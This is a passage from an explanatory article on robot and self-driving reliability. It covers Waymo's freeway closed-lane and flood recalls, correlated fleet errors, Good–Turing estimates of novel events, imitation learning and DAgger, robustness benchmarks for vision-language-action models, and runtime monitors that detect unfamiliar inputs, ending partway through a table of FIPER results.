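Three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November, the day before a Waymo tried to pass the police traffic break on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. The DMV noted that the new incidents happened after Waymo had made corrections in response to the May incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

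The latest filing on the problem is number 26E086, the closed-lane recall of 19 November. The Straits Times reports that it concerns "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. According to AutoSpies, a car-news site, the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The Burlingame entries would be among the eight if Potter's date is right, but may be the three on 9 November if it is wrong.

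Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the regulator called them recurring. Both descriptions can be fair. The company provides over half a million trips a week, so it provided nearly three million in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Eleven entries in that time are about one per 260,000 trips, or nearly two a week. (The rate per freeway trip must be higher, but Waymo has not published how many trips use freeways.)

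Construction zones are novel at most in a weak sense. Every experienced driver has passed hundreds of them, with their cones, signs and trucks, but they may have been unfamiliar to software that had carried the public on freeways for only a few months. A company that opens freeways to its cars has to expect closed lanes, however, so its decision to operate there is also part of the explanation.

### One program in thousands of cars

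Seven human drivers who pass the same badly placed cones are unlikely to all make the same mistake. If each independently has a 1% chance of driving through, the chance that all seven do so is 0.01⁷, or one in 100 trillion. The errors of cars with identical software are not independent. If the software misreads an arrangement of cones once, it will probably misread it again when the next car arrives under similar conditions.

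This may be why the entries came in clusters of five, seven and three. In an earlier case in Phoenix, a second Waymo hit a towed pickup minutes after the first had hit it. The public accounts do not establish that every car in a cluster met the same closure. Cars can also share a faulty map or route suggestion, but that too would be a common cause, so the entries would be no more independent.

The same uniformity helps with repairs. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in about two weeks in June, and nobody could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly. The company can also take every car off the freeways at once. Until an error is found and fixed, however, it is present in every car, so a single incident should make the company suspect the entire fleet.

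A fleet could also share warnings, so that when one car enters a closed lane, the others don't follow. This only works if the first car detects its mistake, because it won't send a warning if it still classifies the lane as open.

### A flooded road

Waymo's flood recall of May 2026 involved a danger that the software did detect. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and continued. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on higher-speed roads.

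A camera or lidar may have no good way to tell a puddle from deep water, because the surface hides the road. But the software had classified the water as potentially impassable and still only slowed the car. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but a slower car can still lose control or stall in deep water.

A simple calculation shows how a planner could treat such a warning. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, L the loss from driving into deep water, and c the cost of stopping for no good reason. Stopping is better whenever

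p × L > c

If driving into deep water is 500 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop when the probability that the water is deep exceeds 1/500, or 0.2%. Stopping can therefore be the right choice even when the water is almost certainly shallow. An unnecessary stop is more dangerous on a fast road because the stopped car may be hit from behind. That may explain why the defect affected only faster roads, although Waymo has not said so.

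On the day of the incident, Waymo first restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes, but did not change how they handled water. The permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). CBS News reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

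Keeping the cars away from floods is a reasonable stopgap that doesn't require them to get better at recognizing floods. But somebody has to predict where the water will be, so it protects better against forecast storms than against a burst pipe.

Floods may have been rare for this fleet, but the software did not mistake this one for a dry road. More training images of floods would not help much if the planner still responded to a flood by driving on slowly.

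### Why new kinds of event keep arriving

Each of these problems led to a repair, so one might expect a fleet to run out of surprises eventually. A result from statistics gives a way to estimate how far away that is. The British mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking wartime codes. The Good–Turing estimate is

P(next event is of an unseen kind) ≈ N₁ / N

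Here N is the number of events recorded so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. The reasoning takes three steps:

1. Pick one of the N recorded events at random and pretend that it was the last to arrive.
2. It would have been a new kind of event on arrival only if none of the other N − 1 events was of the same kind.
3. That is true of exactly N₁ of the N events, so the chance is N₁/N. The chance for the next real event should be about the same.

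Suppose a company has logged 100,000 unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and 400 of those kinds appear only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is then about 400/100,000, or 0.4%. Among the next 2,000 unusual events, the company should expect about eight new kinds. It can calculate this without knowing what the new kinds will be or how many kinds exist in total.

The estimate falls slowly when there is a long tail, meaning a great many kinds of event that are each very rare. If a thousand kinds each occur once in 100 million trips, the fleet, at half a million trips a week, meets about five of them in the first week. After a year and 26 million trips, 77% of the kinds have still not occurred, and the fleet meets almost four new ones a week. After four years it still meets nearly two new ones a week, even if engineers have fixed every earlier problem perfectly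 on the day it appeared.

A larger fleet encounters rare events more often. Something that happens once in a million trips occurs about every two weeks at Waymo's current volume, while a person who drives twice a day would need nearly 1,400 years to make that many trips. Human drivers collectively meet these events too, but each one surprises a different person, who has to improvise, and hardly anybody counts them.

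Several assumptions behind the estimate fit a robotaxi fleet badly. It treats events as independent draws from an unchanging world, but one badly marked closure can affect five cars in a day. Expansion is a bigger problem. Waymo added freeways in Miami in May 2026 and in Austin in September, and enlarged its Californian service area in August. Nobody can tell from a Phoenix log how many new kinds of event will occur in a city with different weather and road layouts, so the estimate will tend to be too low just after a launch.

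The answer also depends on what counts as a kind of event. If "closed freeway lane" is one kind, nothing about the events in November was new. If an overlooked ramp sign and a gap between cones count separately, small differences in layout can create a practically endless number of kinds. People would use the broad category because they understand what a closure is for. The software's categories are in effect narrower if a fix for one layout does not work for the next. The problem's return in November suggests that this may have happened, but a fix that was simply too weak would produce the same pattern.

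Not all new kinds of event are dangerous. A car that meets a parade of people dressed as bananas for the first time will probably wait. The useful measure for safety is the rate of new events that the car handles badly. This is lower than the rate of all new events, and Good–Turing estimates it only if the company logs those failures separately.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Most of the available evidence suggests that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, and the incidents above do not show otherwise. Potter reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year. Both can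 be true because the fleet grew. For example, if the cars drive four times as far and crash a quarter less often per mile, the number of crashes triples.

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. Their rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, and they did not have a significantly higher rate for any of the 11 crash types.

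The researchers worked for Waymo, which is a reason for caution, but the crash data came from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. Human crash rates are harder to establish because drivers don't report many minor collisions, so the comparison relies partly on an estimate of the unreported ones. The study also covered only 56.7 million miles, too few to compare deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one over that distance.

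The study's dates are a greater limitation for the events in this section. Its data end ten months before Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public, so it cannot show how the cars perform on freeways. An average over many miles also mostly reflects ordinary driving. Software can prevent many of the common crashes caused by impatient or distracted drivers and still handle a closed lane worse than a new driver would.

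Crash statistics leave out the freeway incursions when nobody is hit. According to AutoSpies, none of the 11 entries in October and November caused a collision or an injury. This is only limited reassurance, because 11 cases are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of a collision, 11 in a row would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). The true risk may be far lower. Road workers, who had relied on the cones to keep traffic out, are the most exposed to it.

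## Robots whose movements are learned from examples

In many newer robot arms, a single network, called a policy, turns camera images directly into movements. The self-driving cars in Tempe and San Francisco instead had separate steps for recognition, prediction and planning. Engineers usually train the policy by imitation learning, in which a person performs a task many times, often by steering the arm remotely, and the network learns to output the movements the person made in each situation.

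This training closely resembles that of an image classifier, with a demonstrated movement in place of a label. Unlike a classifier's answer, however, a policy's movement changes the next image the camera records.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a person always gripped a bottle in the middle when demonstrating how to pour, but the robot grips it slightly too high. The bottle swings differently when the arm tilts it, and no demonstration includes that swing. The robot's next movement is therefore more likely to be wrong, and may take the arm even further from anything in its training data.

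Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give their result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J(π) is the policy's expected total cost over T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π*) is the demonstrator's cost. The error rate ε is how often the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator encountered. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the added cost can reach 0.01 × 100² = 100 units, which means every step goes wrong. If errors did not compound, the added cost would be 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit.

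T counts twice because an error can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. An error rate of 1% over 100 steps averages one error per attempt. In the worst case, the policy always makes that error on the first step and never recovers, so all 100 steps go wrong even though it would match the demonstrator in 99% of the demonstrated situations. If the policy has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step and never recovers, about 37 steps go wrong on average.

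Most tasks allow some recovery from mistakes, and Ross and colleagues show how this limits the added cost. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The robot's total added cost is then at most uεT, with ε now measured in the situations that the robot itself reaches. If u is 3, the bound in the example drops from 100 units to 3. A robot that misses the corner of a towel can reach for it again, but u is much larger when the robot can knock a glass off the table, because it can't undo the damage.

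### Corrections for the robot's own mistakes

Ordinary demonstrations contain few mistakes, so they rarely show how to recover from one. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
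4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, retrain the policy, and return to step 2.

The expert can also control some of the steps during early rounds, because a barely trained policy may otherwise reach situations that a better one never would. If there are enough rounds and the task allows recovery from mistakes, the bound on the added loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². In the researchers' experiments, DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

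Video games are convenient for DAgger because crashes do no damage. On a physical robot, somebody has to let an unreliable policy move a real arm and then work out what they would have done from an awkward position. DAgger also covers only the situations that come up during training, so if nobody puts a glass teapot on the table, the expert never corrects how the robot handles one.

### From an instruction to a movement

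A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network already trained on large collections of images and text, which is supposed to help it handle unfamiliar objects such as the teapot. The network divides the camera images into patches and the instruction into words or parts of words, then converts each piece into a vector. Its layers combine these vectors, so the word "lemon" can influence how the network processes the part of the image that shows the lemon.

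*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) describes two main ways to turn the result into movement. OpenVLA, an openly available model, outputs movements much as a chatbot outputs text, one token at a time. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a separate component that starts with random numbers and refines them over several passes into a series of movements. Each movement consists of a few numbers, typically for the gripper's change in position, its rotation and how far it opens.

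π0.5 can plan and carry out 50 such movements before it uses a new image. One might expect a robot to cope better with surprises if it looked more often. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested this with five policies and five kinds of change in the middle of a task. The average success rate was 21.6% when the robots carried out each plan in full, 24.1% when they stopped halfway to look again, and 19.2% when they looked after every eighth of a plan. Fresh images help only if the policy can respond to them properly.

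The broad pretraining is meant to help robots understand instructions and adapt to new situations, according to Mehta and colleagues. Ideally, a robot could pick up a lemon without a single lemon demonstration, because it would know lemons from photographs and grasping from other objects. But learning to move may weaken some of what the network learned before. Xu trained simple classifiers to read 12 properties of objects from the internal activity of seven VLAs and of the vision-language models underneath them. After robot training, 11 of the 12 properties were harder to read from the activity for the object's name, and fragility and mass were among those that declined most. The activity for the camera image changed little. (A property that a simple classifier can't read may still be there in a more complicated form.)

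### Changing one condition at a time

Researchers most often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Many models succeed in over 95% of attempts. However, *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the objects shifted too little for a person to notice. A high score is therefore little evidence of how well a model would perform in unfamiliar conditions.

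Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed seven conditions one at a time and tested ten models. These are the success rates, in percent, of three models that did well on the original tasks:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
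| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Arrangement of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Performance fell most overall when the camera viewpoint or starting pose changed. Either change alters which movement is right for a given image, while a new background changes how the scene looks but not where the arm has to go. Some of the camera changes were small, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees.

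Changes in lighting did less harm to models with a second camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three of these models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

Adding objects to the table made little difference to several of the models, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding altogether once the target was more than 0.2 units from its usual place on the simulator's scale, and that π0.5 did so at about 0.4 units. The arm often reached for where the object had been during training.

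The instruction had little effect on what the robots did. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both on the table, success fell almost to zero because the robots still tended to go for the soup. So a model that still succeeds when an instruction is reworded may not be using the instruction at all. Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction with "xxx" and saw nearly the same movements as before. When they removed the target, a bottle of salad dressing, the robot grasped at the empty spot. A policy always outputs some movement, so it needs a separate alarm to stop it when the target is missing.

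Scores have improved since then. In one of the better results, *RoboSeed* (2026) tested the model ABot-M0 on all 10,030 variants in LIBERO-Plus without any extra training on them. ABot-M0 succeeded on 80.0%, compared with 96.8% on ordinary LIBERO. The best model that Fei and colleagues tested without extra training reached 69.6%. Most policies describe movements in fixed coordinates, so the same reach becomes a different set of numbers when the arm starts somewhere else. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) introduces a model that instead selects a local set of coordinates based on what it observes. This model scored 66.0% with changed starting poses and 69.7% with changed cameras, both far below its 98.3% under changed lighting.

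Changes can also lower success rates much more together than separately. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, five policies succeeded in 70% to 99% of attempts when either of two changes was made alone, but in only 9% to 13% when both were made at once. If the two effects had been independent, π0.5 would have succeeded about two thirds of the time. The benchmark uses eight test tasks, and all five scores are close to one in eight, so the policies may have succeeded at a single task and failed the other seven. That would make the result less general than it first appears.

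### Learning from failed attempts

Some of these failures may come from compounding errors more than from the unfamiliar object itself. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, May 2026) offers evidence for this. The researchers first trained π0.5 only on successful attempts at simulated tasks. They then ran this policy, collected its failures, and used a motion-planning program to work out how the robot could have recovered. Training on these corrections resembles DAgger, with a program in place of the human expert.

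Their full method, AFIL, also learns from the uncorrected failures. It adds a second component to π0.5 that predicts the movements of a failing robot. As the system refines its random numbers into a plan, it combines the two predictions at every pass:

v = v_success − λ · v_failure, where λ = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two predictions. When a successful and a failing robot would move the same way, as is often the case at the start of a reach, θ is zero and the failure prediction has no effect. The more the predictions diverge, the more strongly the system steers away from the failing movement.

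The success rates, in percent, were:

| Task | Successes only | With corrected failures | Full AFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar conditions* | | | |
| Stack cubes | 71.3 | 76.7 | 84.7 |
| Lift a peg upright | 70.7 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Pull a cube to a target | 60.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| Place a bowl and a spoon | 38.6 | 45.3 | 56.7 |
| Place a can and a banana | 39.3 | 56.0 | 71.3 |
| *Unfamiliar conditions* | | | |
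| Lift an unseen cylinder | 14.7 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| Stack cubes among clutter | 16.0 | 41.3 | 48.0 |
| Sort unseen fruit among clutter | 10.7 | 54.7 | 64.0 |

Cube stacking gives the cleanest comparison because the instruction stayed the same. Clutter alone reduced the success rate of the policy trained only on successes from 71.3% to 16.0%. Most of the improvement under unfamiliar conditions came from training on corrected failures. The robot seems to have often come close and then failed to recover from a small error, since practice at recovering should not have helped this much if the policy could not recognize or grasp the new objects at all.

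The test was small. Each unfamiliar task had 75 attempts, three from each of 25 starting arrangements, and each familiar task had 150. Across the three unfamiliar tasks, the success-only policy succeeded 31 times out of 225, the policy with corrected failures 112 times and full AFIL 131 times. The gap of 81 successes between the first two policies is far too large to be chance. Full AFIL's further gain of 19 could partly be luck, although a paired test on two of the familiar tasks also favored the full method.

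The researchers also tried AFIL on a physical arm that had to pick up a yellow cube. The arm succeeded in 46 of 50 attempts with failure prediction on and 25 of 50 with it off. The method can therefore work outside a simulator, but the robot had trained on this same task, so the result is only weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar objects.

### From simulated tables to homes

Developers make much broader claims. Physical Intelligence has shown π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) present the company's newer model as a generalist with "emergent capabilities". According to Zheng and colleagues, π0.7 also learns from attempts of mixed quality, with information about how good each one was, so it does not depend on successes alone.

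Success in an unfamiliar home is valuable evidence because the furniture, lighting and objects all differ from the training data at once, as they would in a customer's home. It is less useful for showing which differences the robot can handle. The developer also chooses the homes and tasks, and has an interest in the outcome.

Researchers at several universities tested π0.5 independently in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, but only in simulation. It succeeded in 93.3% of ordinary attempts, in 66.7% on average when conditions were different from the outset, and in 73.8% when they changed partway through. LingBot-VA, which also learns to predict how a scene will develop, did best of the 17 policies under mid-task changes, but its success rate fell from 98.5% to 81.8%. Simulated images and contact forces differ from real ones, so these percentages can't be taken directly as success rates in a real kitchen.

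### The weight of a milk carton

A robot can succeed with an unfamiliar object without adjusting to it if its usual movement happens to work. Xu tried to distinguish such successes from actual adjustment by making familiar objects heavier in simulation. For example, Xu increased a milk carton's weight from 32 to 309 grams and changed its name in the instruction to "full carton of milk". For open mugs and bowls, Xu added visible coffee or soup and left the instruction unchanged.

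People lift heavier things more slowly. To find out whether the robots did too, Xu compared the first ten commanded movements after each grasp:

R = (average difference between original and heavy attempts) / (average difference among attempts of the same kind)

A value near 1 means that the extra weight changed the movements no more than repeating the task did. Most of the six models tested scored close to 1 with both kinds of hint.

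The exceptions did not respond to weight either. SmolVLA, a small open model, lifted more slowly when the instruction said "full carton of milk", but it also did so for "carton of milk" and "empty carton of milk", so the new wording slowed it regardless of meaning. Two other models lifted faster when they saw a full mug or bowl, whereas a careful person would lift more slowly.

Still, the demonstrations required only one way of lifting, because containers in LIBERO weigh between 5 and 68 grams, about as much as empty ones. For π0.5 and two other models, the ten movements also came from a plan that the policy had made before the arm bore the load. The experiment therefore tested whether a robot anticipates weight. A robot that fails to do so might still react to the weight later. A fixed lift is also not always a problem. One model, VLA-JEPA, lost less than 10 percentage points of success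 with either kind of hint.

### Memorized movements or general skills

Zhou and colleagues conclude that high LIBERO scores mostly reflect rote memorization, because robots grasped at empty spots and still acted when the instruction was "xxx". In the later *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the same group describes the same kinds of failure but is more cautious, writing that they "do not by themselves establish memorization".

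The newer benchmark contains evidence that robot policies do more than play back recorded movements. A robot that only did that would not need live images. In one test, the researchers froze the camera image partway through the task. They report that when nothing else changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about 51 percentage points more often with live images than with frozen ones, so it was using the camera to guide its movements. But when the target object moved partway through, live images raised its success rate only from zero to 5.4%. In another test, the researchers made robots replay movements from an undisturbed attempt after something had changed. On average, this lowered the success rates of five policies by 17 to 41 percentage points compared with letting them continue on their own.

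An incidental cue could also explain why a policy ignores its instructions. If a certain arrangement of objects always appears with the same task in training, the network can infer the task from the scene without using the instruction. It would then repeat the old task when given a new instruction, even if it had not memorized the arm's path.

The case for general skills is strongest where training on some tasks helps with others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave π0.5 ten extra demonstrations for each of eight training tasks, with changes such as an obstacle in the arm's path, then tested it on tasks that were not in this extra training. Its success rate with obstacles rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, which is hard to explain by memorized paths. With changed cameras, it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

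Fei and colleagues found a similarly uneven effect when they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. Because such training includes the kinds of change being tested, a better score does not show that the robot can handle a kind of change it has never encountered.

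OpenVLA and π0 come closer to replaying their demonstrations than the newer models do, but none of them seems to have learned a general skill. Their skills appear to work only when a task is similar enough to the demonstrations, and how similar it must be depends on what has changed. When the target object was in a different position, π0.5 succeeded 62% of the time and OpenVLA-OFT 21%, although OpenVLA-OFT scored higher on the ordinary tasks.

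## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

A runtime monitor is a program that tracks a robot's inputs and behavior while it works and warns when either looks unreliable. Its alarm could, for example, stop a robot arm from grasping at a missing bottle. Most monitors reduce the current situation to a single number, called a score, and raise the alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

### Five scores

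The score that takes the least computation is the highest softmax probability, max p_k, which a classifier computes anyway. A low maximum suggests something unfamiliar, but softmax confidence often stays high on unfamiliar inputs, as explained earlier. More elaborate scores that use the same network don't reliably do better. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no score was best on every dataset, and the softmax maximum did best overall.

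The energy score keeps the overall level of the classifier's scores z, which softmax discards:

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(z_k)

High energy suggests an unfamiliar input. In the earlier warehouse example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.1, while −6, −9 and −10 give 5.9, although "box" gets 94% in both cases. But ordinary training doesn't force the scores to be low on unfamiliar inputs. Far from the training data, a ReLU network's top score can grow without limit, so a very strange input can have very low energy and look especially familiar.

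A third score measures the distance to known examples. It uses the network's internal features h(x), the numbers that the last layer turns into an answer:

d(x) = ‖h(x) − h(x_k)‖

Here x_k is the k-th nearest training example. A variant called the Mahalanobis distance measures from the center of a category and gives less weight to directions in which familiar examples vary a lot. Both distances depend on which details the network kept when it computed the features. If the network learned to ignore the detail that makes an object new, the object's features will be close to those of familiar objects. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a new object differs greatly in meaning from the known ones but has much the same texture or shape.

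Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much their answers y_m disagree:

U(x) = (1/M) Σ_m (y_m − ȳ)²

M is the number of networks and ȳ is their average answer. Training pushes all the networks towards the same answer on familiar data, but not on unfamiliar data. For example, five networks might all predict a collision in about three seconds in a familiar corridor, but give anything from one to six seconds in a strange one. Using M networks takes M times as much computation as using one, and they can still all give the same wrong answer if they learned the same incidental cue. Hodge and colleagues consider such ensembles good enough for testing, but not for most safety-critical uses while a robot is running.

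Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder. An encoder E compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder D rebuilds the image from them:

r(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Engineers train both parts on familiar images only, so they should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. But a blank wall is easy to rebuild even if the robot has never been near it. The error also counts every pixel equally, so a new carpet can raise it more than a small obstacle does.

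### Setting the threshold

Nobody can collect examples of everything a robot might not recognize, so the threshold usually comes from familiar data alone. The standard method, conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Record M successful runs of a familiar task and note the highest score in each.
2. Choose δ, the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm in an ordinary run.
3. Sort the M highest scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

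With 19 runs and δ = 5%, that is position 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest score recorded. If a twentieth run comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the new run exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 1 in 20. This holds for any score, however the scores are distributed. (Practice is often a little looser. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), for instance, simply uses the 90th percentile of the highest scores.)

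The number of runs determines how low the guaranteed limit on false alarms can be. With ten runs, the limit can't be below 1 in 11, and a limit of 1% takes at least 99 runs.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that the guarantee assumes the recorded runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution. A run with something novel in it comes from a different distribution, so conformal prediction does not guarantee that the monitor will catch it. For example, if the monitor's score were a random number unrelated to the camera image, step 3 would still limit false alarms to 5%, but the monitor would catch only about 5% of novel runs because it would flag all runs equally often.

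The limit on false alarms can also fail if ordinary conditions change. A threshold set with data from summer afternoons may produce many more alarms in winter, even if the robot works just as well.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector checks single camera frames, catching 95% of novel frames and wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones. If one frame in 10,000 is novel, then in 10,000 frames the detector correctly flags 0.95 on average and wrongly flags about 500, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are correct.

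At ten frames a second, a robot processes 36,000 frames an hour, so the detector raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. If the robot stopped for each one, it would hardly move. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 ordinary frames. Detecting every novel frame would barely help, because it would add only 0.05 correct alarms per 10,000 frames.

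One remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged frames in a row. If false flags were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and the 1,800 false alarms an hour would drop to four or five. Requiring five in a row would reduce them to about one every 90 hours. Waiting for the third frame delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 44 mph travels about 4 meters. Waiting for the fifth delays it by 0.4 seconds, or about 8 meters. The detector also becomes more likely to miss something that is visible only briefly. If something novel appeared in just three frames, the detector would flag all three 86% of the time. If it appeared in five, the detector would flag all five 77% of the time.

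In practice, false flags are not independent, because a strange reflection can stay in view for several seconds. If false flags always came in bursts of ten frames, the rule of three would still leave 180 false alarms an hour. Combining frames removes isolated errors much better than persistent ones. How long to wait also depends on the kind of change. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. A monitor that compares only the last few seconds would miss the plant growth.

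### Unfamiliar but harmless

A detector can correctly flag an input as unfamiliar when the unfamiliar part poses no danger. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ground robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, every image is unfamiliar, but the ceiling's color doesn't affect whether the robot will hit a wall.

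Their method therefore measures uncertainty about collisions, not about the image:

1. An encoder compresses the unfamiliar image into a range of plausible codes.
2. A decoder turns samples of these codes into several images that resemble the training data.
3. A group of networks predicts, for each of these images, when the robot would crash if it carried out its planned steering.
4. The robot asks a person for help if μ − βσ < 2 seconds, where μ is the average predicted time to a crash, σ is the spread of the predictions and β sets how cautious the robot is.

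With a black ceiling, the rebuilt images may differ in color, but they all show the same corridor, so the predictions agree and σ stays small. With an unfamiliar obstacle, some rebuilt images may show something solid and others open floor, which makes σ large. If β is 2 and μ is 5 seconds, the robot continues when σ is half a second and asks for help when σ is two seconds.

The researchers tested this on images from a small remote-controlled car. They trained the networks in one building and tested them in another with different hallways, floors and ceilings. By adjusting the rules, they could compare how many crashes each one would avert while letting the car drive itself for the same share of the time:

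| Basis for asking for help | Crashes averted, car drives itself 50% of the time | Crashes averted, car drives itself 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| How unlikely the image is | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| Several collision predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Several predictors with rebuilt images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

The image's likelihood, a score closely related to reconstruction error, did worse than asking for help at random, which would avert about half of the crashes if the car asked half the time. Perhaps images from just before a crash, when a plain wall fills the view, were unusually easy to reconstruct. McAllister and colleagues also found that the likelihoods of images from the two buildings overlapped considerably, so the score was of little use for telling them apart.

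Most of the improvement came from collision prediction itself. Rebuilding the images added about two percentage points when the car asked for help often and nothing when it drove itself 90% of the time. The test also assumed that a person asked for help would always prevent the crash.

The method can also fail, because the encoder itself receives unfamiliar images. If it mapped a strange obstacle to a bare floor every time, all the rebuilt images would match and the robot would keep driving. In a simulated test with traffic cones that were new to the car, this did not generally happen, and uncertainty rose when a cone came into view. However, McAllister and colleagues offer no guarantee against this failure, and knew of no method for camera images that had one.

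### FIPER, a monitor with two signals

A robot arm's policy can fail in many ways besides a collision, so predicting collisions alone is not enough. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that needs no examples of failure and combines a measure of unfamiliar input with a measure of the policy's indecision.

One method measures unfamiliarity with two small networks that both receive the policy's internal features. The first, g, has fixed random weights. The second, f, learns to copy g's output on successful runs. The outputs of g are arbitrary, but f can copy them well only for features like those in its training data, so the gap ‖f(h) − g(h)‖ grows as the input becomes less familiar.

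To measure indecision, FIPER has the policy generate between 30 and 256 alternative plans from the same camera image. It divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts what share p_c of the plans puts the gripper in each cell c at a given moment. It then computes the entropy,

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c

and adds up the results for all the moments in the plan. Simple variance would be misleading here. If half of the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is large, but both routes may be fine. Two equally full cells give an entropy of only 1 bit, whereas plans scattered evenly over 16 cells give 4 bits.

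FIPER adds up each signal over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds. It requires both because a policy can handle some unfamiliar scenes, and even successful runs contain moments of indecision. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, with the same type of threshold, FIPER caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs.

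FIPER was tested on three simulated tasks and two with real robots. The tests caused failures by changing details such as the size of the blocks, the shape of an object or the starting position of a chair. Accuracy here is the average of the percentage of failed runs that FIPER flagged and the percentage of successful runs that it did not flag, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Test runs | Accuracy | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest allowed run |
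|---|---|---|---|
| Push blocks into matching boxes (simulated) | 400 | 66% | 32% |
| Stack blocks (simulated) | 800 | 73% | 28% |
| Push a T-shape into place (simulated) | 300 | 71% | 32% |
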